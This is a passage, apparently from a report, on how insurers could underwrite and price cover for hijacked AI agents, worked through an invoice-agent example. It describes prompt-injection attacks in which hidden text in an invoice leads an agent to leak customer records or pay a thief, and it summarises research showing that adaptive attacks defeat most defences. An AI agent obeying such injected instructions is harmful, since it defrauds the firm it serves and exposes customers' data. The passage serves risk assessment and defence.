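The two highest ratios belong to subjects that the early forms almost ignored. But the hardening question does little to separate most applicants, because 96 per cent of firms answered yes. It mainly identifies a few very bad risks. If Marsh McLennan's overall incident rate of 9.6 per cent applies to the same firms, about 8 per cent of the "yes" firms had an incident, compared with 45 per cent of the "no" firms. Marsh McLennan doesn't give the number of firms, so the hardening ratio of 5.58 may be based on very few "no" answers. Fast patching has a lower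 ratio, but it divides the applicants into two sizeable groups. On the same assumption, about 5 per cent of the firms that patch fast had an incident, compared with 11 per cent of the others.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, did surprisingly badly. Most insurers had counted it among their top three controls. Firms that required it for administrators' accounts were slightly more likely to report an incident than firms that didn't, with a ratio of 0.85. Only firms that used it for all of remote logins, administrators' accounts and access to sensitive data did clearly better, with a ratio of 1.44. Marsh had been recommending MFA to its clients, so the weak result makes the study more believable.

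The study looked at each control in isolation, but a firm that patches within a week probably does many other things well too. An underwriter can use the correlation between fast patching and fewer incidents to choose customers, but it doesn't show that forcing a careless firm to patch faster would prevent as many incidents as the correlation suggests.

More recent data suggest that forms should ask how fully a firm uses a control. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that the likelihood of a breach was a further 10 per cent lower for each additional 25 per cent of workstations and laptops covered by endpoint detection, software that watches computers for suspicious activity. The analysis used data from thousands of organisations, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025).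 A yes-or-no question does not capture how fully a control is used. For example, a firm that says a person approves its agent's payments may mean every payment, or only those above $100,000.

### When an answer is false

International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, bought a cyber policy from Travelers in April 2022 and suffered a ransomware attack in May. Reed Smith (2022), a law firm, puts the policy at $1 million. In its application, which its chief executive signed, the company said it used multi-factor authentication (MFA) for administrative access. Travelers alleged that it found after the attack that MFA protected only the firewall, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). Travelers asked a court to rescind the policy, or cancel it as if it had never existed.

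The company agreed to this in August (Insurance Journal, 2022), so no judge ruled on the allegation. The agreement left the company with no cover for any past, present or future claim. Travelers had relied on a signature when it issued the policy, and discovered the problem only when it faced a claim it would otherwise have had to pay.

For about two months in late 2013, anyone on the internet could access the records of some 32,500 patients of Cottage Health, a Californian hospital group. Its insurer, Columbia Casualty, funded a $4.125 million settlement with patients and spent over $1 million more on lawyers and the response to the breach, but reserved the right to reclaim it all. Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) alleged that Cottage had given false answers on its insurance application. Cottage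 had answered "Yes" when asked whether it checked for security patches weekly and installed them within 30 days, whether it replaced factory settings, and whether it audited each year the outside firms that held its sensitive data.

Columbia Casualty also cited an exclusion for any failure to "continuously implement the procedures and risk controls" that Cottage had described in its application. The exclusion did not apply if an employee bypassed a control through negligence. Under such a clause, a policyholder can lose cover if it stops following its application answers at any time during the policy.

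The courts were slow to reach the exclusion. Business Insurance (2015) reported that a federal judge had dismissed an earlier version of the suit without ruling on the exclusion. The law firm Winston & Strawn attributed the dismissal to the policy's requirement to try mediation first. *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told* (Sistrunk, 2017) reports that a court then paused the second suit to let a parallel state case go ahead, and that Columbia Casualty was appealing the pause in May 2017.

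An insurer refused a claim from the city of Hamilton, Ontario, under a narrower clause. The policy excluded losses whose root cause was a lack of multi-factor authentication (MFA), Global News (2025) reported, and the city had not finished introducing MFA when ransomware struck in February 2024. The local broadcaster CHCH put the claim at C$5 million. An outside review commissioned by the city found that the refusal was consistent with the policy, according to CP24's *Hamilton taxpayers on the hook for full $18.3M cyberattack repair bill* (2025).

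These three approaches would lead to very different payouts for the firm in the invoice example. Suppose its application said that a person approves every payment to a new bank account, and the hijack reveals that nobody does. With an honest application and full cover, the firm would have collected $790,000. If the insurer rescinds the policy, the firm collects nothing. Under a clause like Hamilton's, the firm collects $550,000 for the records leak, which the missing approval step did not cause, but nothing for the $240,000 payment, which that step would probably have stopped. Columbia Casualty's exclusion extended to any loss "in any way involving" the failure. An insurer with that wording could argue that the payment and the leak came from one hijack and refuse both.

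If the answer was true in January but a manager turned off the approval step in March to save time, rescission would be much harder, because the firm told the truth when it applied. Columbia Casualty's exclusion would still apply. Changing what an agent may do can take a few clicks, so an honest firm could easily lose its cover without anyone remembering what it had promised on the form.

### Scans and continuous monitoring

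Insurers have partly replaced questions with their own checks. Trout and colleagues explain that over the past decade, cyber underwriters have relied more on "outside-in" scans, which examine an applicant's security from the internet within minutes. The scans mainly helped insurers sell to small and medium-sized firms, where a manual assessment would cost too much. Large companies with complicated risks still get a closer examination. Cloud companies have also become insurers' partners, because they already hold much of the information about their customers' security settings.

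Some evidence suggests that outside data predict incidents. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* reports that Marsh McLennan compared thousands of organisations that had suffered incidents with others that had not, and found a statistically significant correlation between Bitsight's measurements and incidents. Bitsight sells those measurements, and in a sample that large even a weak correlation can be statistically significant.

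Some insurers keep monitoring customers after selling a policy. At-Bay (2026), a cyber insurer, alerts customers who have activated its email connection when an intruder seems to have taken over a mailbox. Financial fraud made up 30 per cent of its claims in 2025, and about eight in ten of those frauds began with email, so it has a direct interest in catching these intrusions early.

Neither method would reveal much about the invoice agent. An outside scan might find an unpatched mail server, but it can't show the agent's payment limit or its access to customer records. The mailbox alert wouldn't trigger, because the thief sends an ordinary email and never takes over an account. To monitor the agent, an insurer needs the agent's logs and permissions. Trout and colleagues suggest getting some of this data from model providers. A provider can see how heavily a customer uses its model and perhaps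 which tools the agent calls, but it probably can't see the payment limit set by the customer's bank, so the deployer would have to share that.

### Five questions about the invoice agent

Underwriters may not yet be asking enough about agents. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two figures can't be compared directly because the surveys asked different people about different things, but the basis for the underwriters' confidence is unclear.

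Trout and colleagues list dozens of things an underwriter might ask about, from training data to warning labels. Five questions cover most of what matters for a hijacking. The table applies them to the invoice firm, on the assumption that its logs omit the text the model reads and that one finance manager controls the agent's settings.

| Question | The firm's answer | How an insurer could verify it | What makes it go stale |
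|---|---|---|---|
| What does the agent read? | Invoices and email from anyone | Send a harmless invoice from an unknown address | A new inbox or a web-browsing tool |
| What can it reach? | Customer records, email and the payment system | Export the permissions of the agent's accounts | Any new tool or connection |
| What can it do without approval? | Pay up to $250,000 at a time and email anyone | Inspect the bank and email settings, then try a test payment | A new tool or a changed ceiling |
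| What is logged? | Payments and emails, but not the text the model read | Ask the firm to reconstruct one past payment | A new tool with its own log, or a model update that nobody records |
| Who may change its permissions? | One finance manager, acting alone | Read the list of administrators and the history of changes | Staff changes |

An underwriter can check all five with documents and a short test if the firm cooperates. A sixth question, whether the agent ignores instructions hidden in an invoice, would be much harder to verify. The firm can honestly say that it told the agent to ignore them, but the agent's behavior depends on the model, which the provider may change without the firm's involvement.

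An insurer therefore needs to know where the firm enforces each limit. If the bank refuses any payment above $250,000, the limit still holds after a model update, and no text the agent reads can override it. If the limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, hidden text may override it, and how reliably the agent follows it may change with each new version of the model. The question "Is there a payment limit?" on an application form doesn't distinguish these cases, because the answer is "yes" in both.

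The insurer can also use the answers to decide what changes to ask the firm for. The bank could enforce a daily limit on total payments as well as the $250,000 ceiling on each payment. The firm could also stop the agent from retrieving more than, say, 200 customer records a day. At $15 per record, a one-day leak would then cost about $3,000 instead of $600,000. Both limits are easy to verify and work even when an attack goes unnoticed.

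People can start approving an agent's proposals by reflex, so Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers ask for override rates, the share of proposals that people reject or correct. If a firm's reviewer approved all of the last 5,000 payments, either the agent is excellent or the reviewer isn't checking its work. The insurer could find out which by asking the firm to add a few false invoices to the queue.

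Trout and colleagues also think an underwriter can learn a great deal from whoever is in charge of AI risk, for instance by asking them to explain the rule of two. This is a quick way to check whether anyone has thought about the problem, but the answer is easy to rehearse. In this case, the manager could recite the rule perfectly while running an agent that breaks it.

### What red teaming adds

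Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. It tests how an agent behaves when it reads hostile text, which documents can't establish. Trout and colleagues distinguish it from benchmarks, which give scores that are comparable across models but little information about a particular firm's setup. They also distinguish it from performance evaluations, which measure how often an agent fails at its normal work. An invoice agent could process 100,000 genuine invoices without a mistake and still follow an attacker's instructions in the first malicious invoice it receives.

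Two agents on the same model can also fail in different ways, depending on their instructions, tools and safeguards. A test of the firm's own agent is therefore more informative than the provider's published results. Trout and colleagues recommend testing over long exchanges, because a model that refuses a request at first may comply by the tenth message. A thief could pose as a supplier and correspond with the invoice agent for weeks.

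For an agent with several parts, they also recommend chaos testing, which means deliberately introducing faults to see whether they spread. If one agent reads invoices and another makes payments, a tester could corrupt the first agent's output and check whether the second one pays.

An agent's permissions set the upper limit of a loss, so Trout and colleagues claim too much when they argue that red teaming helps to establish that limit. If testers get the invoice agent to send out 5,000 customer records, they have shown that a thief could steal at least 5,000, but a better attacker might get all 40,000. Red teaming is more useful for finding permissions that nobody knew about, such as a forgotten connection to the payroll system.

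An agent that resists every attack in testing may still be hijacked in use. If testers make 300 independent attempts to hijack it and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a thief who sends 100 invoices has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The calculation assumes that the thief's attacks are no better than the testers'.

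The result also applies only to the version tested. A new model, a new tool or a rewritten instruction can change it, which is why Trout and colleagues want firms to repeat the tests regularly. Testers often attack a copy of the system so that no real money moves, but the copy may lack some of the real agent's connections. An underwriter reading a red-team report should therefore ask which version the testers attacked, how many attempts they made, and whether that version had the same tools and data as the agent in use.

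### Attackers who adapt

The most important question is whether the testers changed their attacks after seeing how the defence worked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). The original papers reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences. Attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

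The earlier tests mainly measured resistance to already known attacks. The later figure isn't a forecast for an ordinary firm either, since few thieves would put as much skill and computing power into stealing from one accounts department. But the effort may be worthwhile against a product with many customers. For an underwriter, a vendor's claim to block nearly every attack is weak evidence unless somebody has tried hard to beat that product.

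A public competition gives a better idea of what many people can do by trial and error. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which participants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts against 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, for example by giving out data or taking an illicit financial action. That is only about 3 per cent of attempts, but most of the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

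The competition also found little connection between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. A firm therefore can't assume that a more powerful model will make its agent safer. The agents in both studies ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so an underwriter shouldn't apply the attack success rates directly to an agent that uses a current model. The more lasting finding is that the measured rate depends heavily on how many attempts attackers get and how freely they can adapt.

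Some defences work without detecting attacks. Trout and colleagues single out CaMeL, a design that separates an agent's plan from the data it reads and so gives guarantees that a detector can't. In the invoice example, the agent would plan its steps from the firm's own instructions before opening the invoice. This should prevent the leak, because hidden text could then supply a value, such as an amount, but could not add a step, such as emailing customer records.

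A guarantee that covers only the agent's plan might not prevent theft through a false invoice. Paying the account number on the invoice is part of the agent's job, so an agent following a sound plan would still pay a false one. The firm would still need to compare the number with a supplier record that the agent can't edit. An underwriter should therefore ask what a guarantee covers as well as whether there is one.

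### What the AI standards test

Few insurers can afford to examine every applicant this closely, so Trout and colleagues want them to rely more on certificates. They point out that applicants often give wrong answers on questionnaires, through misunderstanding or dishonesty, and that a common standard could stop underwriters from dropping awkward questions to win business. The four schemes most likely to be used treat prompt injection very differently.

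AIUC-1, the standard that Trout's employer maintains, is the only one of the four written with insurance in mind. ISO 42001, published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets out how an organisation should manage AI in general. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also from 2023, is voluntary guidance. STAR for AI is a public register where companies record how they meet the AI controls listed by the Cloud Security Alliance, the industry association that runs it.

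| Scheme | What it requires on prompt injection | Who checks | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Adversarial testing by outsiders at least every quarter | Independent auditors | AIUC, which also sells the insurance, and the auditors and testers |
| ISO 42001 | No set test; the firm assesses its own risks and chooses controls | Certification bodies | Certification bodies, consultants and the sellers of the standard |
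| NIST framework | No required test; a 2024 companion document names prompt injection and suggests red teaming | Nobody | Consultants; NIST gives the framework away |
| STAR for AI | Controls on hostile input, without a fixed set of attacks | The firm itself at the basic level, outside certifiers above it | The Alliance, through membership and training, and certifiers |

For the invoice firm, an ISO 42001 certificate would show that somebody is responsible for AI risk and that the firm reviews it regularly, but the firm could earn it without anyone testing its agent with a hostile invoice. A basic STAR entry is closer to the old cyber questionnaire, although publishing the answers may make firms more careful about what they say. If the firm follows the NIST framework, the underwriter has nothing to verify unless the firm shares its test results.

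AIUC-1 comes closest to what an underwriter needs, since it requires repeated attacks on the product itself. But the tests can be three months apart, so if a firm changes its model in the first week, the new version could go untested for most of that time. A pass also depends on how hard the testers tried. Trout and colleagues say that a certificate is only a baseline, because the same certified agent is far more dangerous when it trades shares than when it summarises documents.

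AIUC also has conflicting incentives about how strict to make its standard. A company that insures the firms it certifies should want a strict standard, because lax certification leads to claims. But AIUC earns money from sales while other insurers carry the losses. Those insurers can withdraw their backing if claims are high, though perhaps only after several years of lax certification. In every scheme that offers outside certification, the applicant pays for the examination and can usually choose the examiner.

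Trout and colleagues would eventually like a single score for agents, similar to the one that American property insurers use for fire protection. The Insurance Services Office rates communities from 0 to 105.5 on their emergency communications, fire departments and water supply, and better scores bring lower premiums. Adding up points for agents would be risky even if the score were used only to rank applicants and not to set premiums. A good water supply partly makes up for a distant fire station, but good staff training does nothing to stop an agent that can pay $250,000 to a stranger on its own. A score for agents would need an override, so that an agent with all three dangerous powers and no approval step rates badly however well the firm does on everything else.

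## How a premium can be calculated

After an underwriter examines an applicant's agents, the insurer has to turn the findings into a premium. A car insurer can look up how often similar drivers crashed in earlier years. Nobody has such a record for hijacked agents, but cyber insurers also started with almost no claims history, and many of their pricing methods are available in public filings.

### How cyber insurers set prices with little data

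American states require licensed insurers to file their rates, which must not be "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory". For *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (2019), Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues collected 235 cyber filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. Sixty-nine of them contained a distinct rate schedule, the set of tables and formulas an insurer uses to calculate a premium.

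Nineteen schedules charged a flat rate, and four of these adjusted it for broad hazard groups. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, a set of slides by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, shows the arithmetic for one policy aimed at small businesses. The insurer put the yearly chance of a computer attack at 0.20 per cent and the average cost at $49,800, which gives an expected loss of $99.60. It divided that by 0.65, to leave 35 per cent of the premium as a "profit load", and charged $153.

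The other 50 schedules started from a base rate and multiplied it by a series of factors. In one example, the base rate for a company with assets between $100 million and $250 million is $7,000 for a $1 million limit. Raising the limit to $5 million multiplies the premium by 2.987 rather than 5, to about $20,900, because few losses are large enough to use the extra cover. An industry factor then adjusts the premium. A construction company's factor of 0.85 lowers it to about $17,800, and a health care provider's factor of 1.20 raises it to about $25,100.

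Thirty-nine of the 50 also considered security. One Californian insurer asked whether the applicant had a written security policy and whether it reviewed the policy every year. The insurer multiplied the premium by 0.80 to 0.90 if both answers were yes and by 1.10 to 1.20 if both were no, and the underwriter chose the exact factor within each range. The construction company's premium would therefore be as low as $14,200 with the best answers and as high as $21,300, or 50% more, with the worst.

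Insurers had little evidence for most of these numbers. In fifty-six filings, they explained to state examiners how they had chosen their prices. Some used surveys and academic or government reports, while others relied on their underwriters' judgment or looked at what competitors charged. In the slides, Romanosky and colleagues paraphrase one insurer's account of studying its competitors' rates as "We're using someone else's guess." One insurer had received no claims in three years. Another used ten years of fiduciary liability claims, which concern matters such as the mismanagement of pension funds, to estimate how its losses would grow, because those policies had similar limits. A third took its limit factors from professional liability insurance.

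Copying a competitor's price can be reasonable, since that price may reflect claims the copier has never seen. It stops working when every insurer copies and none has claims data. Outsiders may also find it harder to check the prices of AI policies, because insurers can avoid some state requirements by selling in the nonadmitted market. Romanosky and colleagues could find policy wordings for that market but no rate schedules.

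### A formula for AI agents

Trout and colleagues, who include Romanosky, propose a formula for agents that also multiplies a series of factors:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of one incident. Insurers can estimate much of it from losses that didn't involve AI, since notifying 40,000 customers costs about the same whether an employee or an agent leaked their records. Trout and colleagues would also use red teaming to find the worst case, although the agent's permissions give a more reliable upper limit on the loss.

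Probability is the chance of an incident per unit of exposure, and Trout and colleagues accept that it is harder to estimate. Until insurers have enough claims, they would use performance evaluations. Unlike claims records, which describe an industry average and last year's systems, these evaluations describe the current version of one customer's system. But they cover only normal work, without an attacker, so to estimate the probability of hijacking, an insurer would need the success rate from adversarial tests. Trout and colleagues use those tests mainly to estimate severity.

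Exposure is the amount of use. Insurers usually approximate it with revenue or headcount, but neither distinguishes a firm with one occasional document summariser from one with fleets of customer-service agents. Trout and colleagues would prefer to count calls to the model or tokens processed, much as some motor insurers record how a commercial fleet is driven. Light users would then stop subsidising heavy ones. But a token count can be a poor measure of exposure to hijacking. An agent that summarises a million internal reports uses many tokens but reads nothing from outsiders, whereas the invoice agent uses fewer tokens but mostly reads documents from outsiders. The number of documents received from outsiders would be a better measure.

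The system term adjusts the price for the agent's design and safeguards. Cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 per cent for excellent security, according to Trout and colleagues, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 per cent based on engineers' safety reports. An insurer must not count the same safeguard twice. If testers attacked the agent with its injection filter switched on, their success rate already reflects the filter, and the firm shouldn't get a further discount for it.

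This term also needs a wide range. An agent that loses its access to customer records can no longer leak them, so the right factor for that part of the risk is close to zero. A schedule whose factors run from 0.80 to 1.20 can't reflect that change.

The sector term adjusts for differences between businesses, such as a bank, where an error can bring in regulators, and a shop's stockroom. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for losses that hit many policyholders at once. The final division allows for profit, as in the flat-rate schedule, and in practice also for the insurer's costs.

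### Pricing the invoice example

Suppose the invoice firm receives 20 hostile invoices a year. Each has a 0.5 per cent chance of hijacking the agent, and staff notice in time to stop the damage in half of the hijackings. That gives 0.05 losses a year, or one every 20 years. The insurer pays $790,000 for each loss after the retention, so the expected insured loss is $39,500 a year. If costs and profit take 35 per cent of the premium, the insurer charges $39,500 divided by 0.65, or about $61,000. This calculation sets the system, sector and accumulation terms to 1.

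The premium rises in proportion to the success rate, which is also the number an underwriter knows least about.

| Success rate per hostile invoice | Losses per year | Expected insured loss | Premium |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | $7,900 | about $12,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.05 | $39,500 | about $61,000 |
| 5% | 0.5 | $395,000 | about $608,000 |

The lowest rate matches the earlier pooling example, in which one firm in a hundred has a loss each year. At the highest rate, the firm would pay $608,000 a year to insure against a loss of $790,000, and it would do better to switch the agent off. A 25 per cent discount for good security would cut the middle premium to about $46,000, a small change compared with the fifty-fold gap between the top and bottom rows.

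The premium also depends on what staff are assumed to catch. If they stop the payment in half of the hijackings but never catch the email, the insurer still pays $550,000 for the leaked records in every hijacking. The expected insured loss rises to $67,000 and the premium to about $103,000.

An underwriter who can't choose between the three success rates should average the expected losses rather than use the middle rate. If all three rates seem equally likely, the average expected loss is about $147,000, and the premium should be about $227,000. Uncertainty alone makes the cover nearly four times as expensive as it would be at the middle rate, because the high rate accounts for most of the average.

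Other pricing methods add an explicit charge for bad outcomes. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation in which language models play firms choosing between insurance quotes, starts with the expected loss and adds charges for stress losses and expenses. It also uses a pricing multiplier of 2.95, partly to cover the cost of capital. Multiplying the invoice firm's $39,500 by 2.95, without the other charges, would give a premium of about $117,000. The multiplier is an assumption of the simulation, and the researchers vary it between 2.65 and 3.25.

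Even $61,000 looks high. Under the filed schedule described above, a construction company would pay about $17,800 for an entire cyber policy with the same $5 million limit. Either the assumption of 20 hostile invoices at 0.5 per cent is too pessimistic for an ordinary firm, or an insurer that adds agent cover for a few thousand dollars is badly undercharging.

### Why a test's success rate is not a claim rate

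A red team reports the share of its attempts that succeeded. The number of claims depends on that share, but also on whether thieves target the firm, how often they try and when they give up.

A thief who fails can send another invoice. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of hijacking the agent, 200 independent attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one hijack. If the thief stops after the first hijack and staff still prevent the damage half the time, the expected insured loss is about $250,000 and the premium about $385,000. This is more than six times the original premium, although the agent and its test result are the same.

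The attempts may not be independent either. A success rate of 0.5 per cent could mean that every hostile text works once in 200 tries, or that one text in 200 works every time and the rest never do. A tester who tries each text once would report the same rate in both cases. But in the second case, a thief who buys the same product can experiment in private to find the text that works, then hijack the firm's agent with a single invoice containing it.

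Thieves are also likely to prefer to attack agents that can make large payments, or products that many firms use. A firm that has received odd invoices may know it is a target, while its insurer doesn't. Such a firm has more reason to buy cover, which makes adverse selection worse.

A premium calculated from test results can also be too high. Testers attack every agent they examine, but many firms may never receive a hostile invoice, especially while thieves can still make money by deceiving employees. The figure of 20 invoices a year is a guess, and halving it halves the premium. Without some record of real attacks, an underwriter can't tell whether the premium is too high or too low.

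### What loss data exist

There are very few public records of actual losses. EchoLeak led to no known loss, and Darktrace counted a handful of confirmed victims as of May. Nobody knows how many exposed agents were in use over the same period, so an underwriter can't calculate a yearly rate from that count.

Incident databases contain many more cases, but most are other kinds of AI failure. Trout and colleagues note that public databases rarely, if ever, give the exact cost in dollars. They also report that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tried to compare incidents with use. From 2023 to 2025, its index of incidents roughly doubled each year while its index of use grew by about 350 per cent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent over the period.

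That is encouraging, but Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions. The incident index also combines many kinds of misuse and harmful output. The fall doesn't mean premiums should have fallen, because a firm whose use grew as fast as the index would still have had twice as many incidents each year.

American insurers have had to tell regulators how many cyber claims they receive, how much they pay in losses and how many policies they have in force, according to the *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025) from NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. The incident databases lack both policy counts and loss amounts. But the items the report lists don't include the cause of each claim, so claims involving hijacked agents couldn't be separated from the rest.

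Surveys give much higher numbers. In September, the email security company IRONSCALES commissioned a survey of 501 American IT and security managers at companies with 1,000 to 10,000 employees. *AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 77 per cent said an AI agent had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content in the past year, and 57 per cent had a confirmed case. An underwriter who took 77 per cent as the yearly chance of the $790,000 loss would charge about $936,000, which is more than the loss.

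The survey's definition of an incident explains much of this. Hinton asked IRONSCALES's chief executive, Eyal Benishti, whether an AI tool summarising a phishing email would count even if nobody acted on the summary, and he said yes. Respondents also reported more serious outcomes. About a quarter said an AI tool had exposed sensitive information, and a similar share said one had wrongly triggered a payment, workflow or system change. But these answers include suspected cases, and an agent can do either without an attacker.

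Benishti said IRONSCALES had no data on financial losses, and the survey didn't ask about insurance. The company also sells protection against these attacks. The survey is more useful for measuring exposure than losses. Among companies that use agents, 49 per cent let them reach email or messaging, and 30 per cent let them reach finance, billing, procurement or payment systems.

Losses can also be estimated from market prices. Woods, Moore and Simpson, in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, took prices from 26 insurers' filings and worked backwards to the losses they implied. The same method gives a crude estimate for agents. By the earlier calculation, AgentInsured's anonymous prices allow for one invoice-sized loss a year for every 27 to 80 policies, or a frequency of about 1 to 4 per cent. Such a policy also covers other failures, so the implied rate for hijacking alone would be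 lower.

This method depends on insurers knowing something about the risk. Combining many independent guesses can cancel out individual errors, but Romanosky and colleagues found insurers basing their prices on one another's. If 26 prices all copy one guess, combining them doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

### How many claims an insurer needs

Actuaries traditionally require 1,082 claims before an insurer can rely entirely on its own claims, which they call full credibility. The rule treats claims as independent random events. If an insurer expects *n* claims, the standard deviation of the actual number is √*n*, and nine times out of ten the actual number falls within 1.645√*n* of *n*. For that margin to be no more than 5 per cent of *n*, the insurer needs (1.645 ÷ 0.05)², or about 1,082 claims.

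At 0.05 losses a year per policy, that many claims would take about 21,600 policy-years. An insurer with 1,000 customers like the invoice firm would wait nearly 22 years, and one with 5,000 would wait more than four. On Trout and colleagues' estimate, the length of task that agents can complete would double 13 times during the shorter wait. The rule covers only the frequency of claims. If their size also varies, with a standard deviation equal to the average, the insurer needs twice as many claims.

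However, an insurer can learn a good deal before its data meet the demanding standard of full credibility. With 1,000 customers, it would expect 50 claims in the first year, enough to estimate the frequency to within about 23 per cent. The insurer could not make fine distinctions between customers with that estimate, but it could easily tell the $12,000 risk in the table from the $608,000 one.

Before reaching full credibility, insurers traditionally divide their number of claims by 1,082 and take the square root to get the weight for their own claims. They give the rest of the weight to their earlier estimate. Suppose an insurer expected 50 claims, a frequency of 0.05, but received 80, a frequency of 0.08. The weight is about 27 per cent, so the insurer would raise its estimated frequency only to about 0.058. Yet if the original estimate were right, 80 claims would be more than four standard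 deviations above the average. An insurer facing a fast-changing risk should react more strongly than the traditional rule allows.

Old claims data is a harder problem to fix than too few claims. Trout and colleagues say that useful claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set premiums. By then the invoice firm may have changed its model, its tools and its payment limit, and thieves may have found a better text. Fifty claims from a single campaign would also contain less information than the formula assumes, because they would mostly show how well one text worked.

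Trout and colleagues also argue that if old claims quickly lose their value, an insurer that starts early can't protect its lead for long by keeping its data secret, so it has less reason to refuse to share them.

### Pricing from an agent's own logs

An insurer can set premiums without waiting for claims if it can learn from the work agents do every day. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing each task from the agent's trace (the log of its tool calls and messages) and what the customer has at stake.

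The method first sorts every action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message or making a payment. It then scores the action on five qualities: how irreversible it is, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent is, how early in the task it comes, and how clearly the log could show that the agent caused a loss. The total score is the irreversibility multiplied by a weighted sum of the other four. Reading a file has an irreversibility of 0, so its total score is always 0. Irreversibility is 0.80 for sending an outside message, 0.90 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion.

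The score for the task is 60 per cent the average score of its actions and 40 per cent the average score of its riskiest ones, so that a dangerous action still raises the score noticeably when most of the others are harmless. A curve, adjusted for each type of work, converts this score into a probability of loss. The method then estimates the size of the loss, applies the policy's deductible and limit, and reduces the result when the cause would be hard to prove. The premium is the expected loss with a margin, plus a charge based on the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes.

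Xu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that repairs a program and then converts a company's live database to a new format. Eight of its ten steps only read or test things and score 0. The conversion scores 0.621, mostly because the agent overwrites live records without a trial run. The method estimates about a 22 per cent chance of a loss, with $29,200 at stake, which gives an expected loss of $6,453 and a premium of $12,324. Few customers would pay that much to insure one task. Having a person check the conversion first would make more sense, and the method can trigger that check before the step runs.

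The researchers tested the pricing on 25,000 simulated tasks for four kinds of customer, from read-only users with an average of $2,000 at stake to financial departments with $250,000. A single price for every task missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700, compared with $569 for prices based on the traces.

The simulation made this result fairly easy to achieve, because the researchers drew a true probability of failure for each task and then generated the trace's risk scores from that probability with some noise. The resulting estimates ranked tasks almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.948. Real traces were less informative. On 5,000 coding traces, the method scored 0.637 at telling failures from successes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

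A second experiment used 1,000 real coding traces. When the method chose which tasks to stop or send for review, it intervened in 18.8 per cent of them, and the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases fell by 72 per cent, to about $3,100. A simpler rule, which applied whenever the agent used a dangerous type of tool, intervened in 25.7 per cent of tasks, and the average loss in the worst cases was about $5,000. More accurate premiums without intervention left these losses unchanged.

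The traces were real, but the researchers assigned the losses by rule. An expert reviewer accepted 295 of 300 suggested labels, which suggests that the rules are sensible but doesn't show that the dollar amounts are right. Xu and colleagues say their results compare pricing methods and do not provide final rates.

Neither experiment included an adversary, and the scoring system is weak against attacks that resemble an agent's normal work. A completed payment has an irreversibility of 0.90 whether the money goes to a supplier or a thief. The invoice agent normally reads and pays invoices, so a trace of the theft would look much like any other. The leak would stand out more, since a search that returns 40,000 records affects far more than usual.

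Xu and colleagues recalculated their results 500 times with random errors in the losses, review costs and action labels, but the errors a thief causes would not be random. Their mathematical argument that insurers can learn prices from traces also assumes that tasks are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which would not hold if attackers changed their methods. The researchers leave deliberate attacks to exclusions and to a fresh assessment whenever the model changes. An exclusion for attacks would remove the cover the invoice firm wanted to buy.

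An insurer could estimate its expected losses accurately and still become insolvent. In further simulations, Xu and colleagues checked how often a year's premiums covered that year's claims and administrative costs without outside capital. Premiums were sufficient in 23.8 per cent of trials with a modest charge for extreme losses and in 79.8 per cent with a charge more than three times as large, but fewer customers bought cover at the higher charge.

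### Whether a rough price is good enough

Trout and colleagues respond to the shortage of data by citing commercial nuclear power, which they say insurers priced with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s despite extremely limited data. Trout had already drawn lessons for AI from nuclear power in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Nuclear insurers had few accidents to go on, but they could set premiums using engineers' reports on each plant, much as an insurer might use tests of an agent.

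A price for rare events is hard to check. If an insurer correctly expects an average of one accident every 20 years, it still has a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in the first ten. If the true rate is half as high, that chance is 78 per cent. Ten years without an accident is therefore only weak evidence about which rate is right.

Governments also limited what nuclear insurers had to price. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for a nuclear accident in the United States at the maximum insurance available to the industry. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a layered arrangement under the Paris Convention, an international treaty on nuclear liability. Private insurance provides at least €700 million, national funds add at least €500 million, and international funds add at least €300 million.

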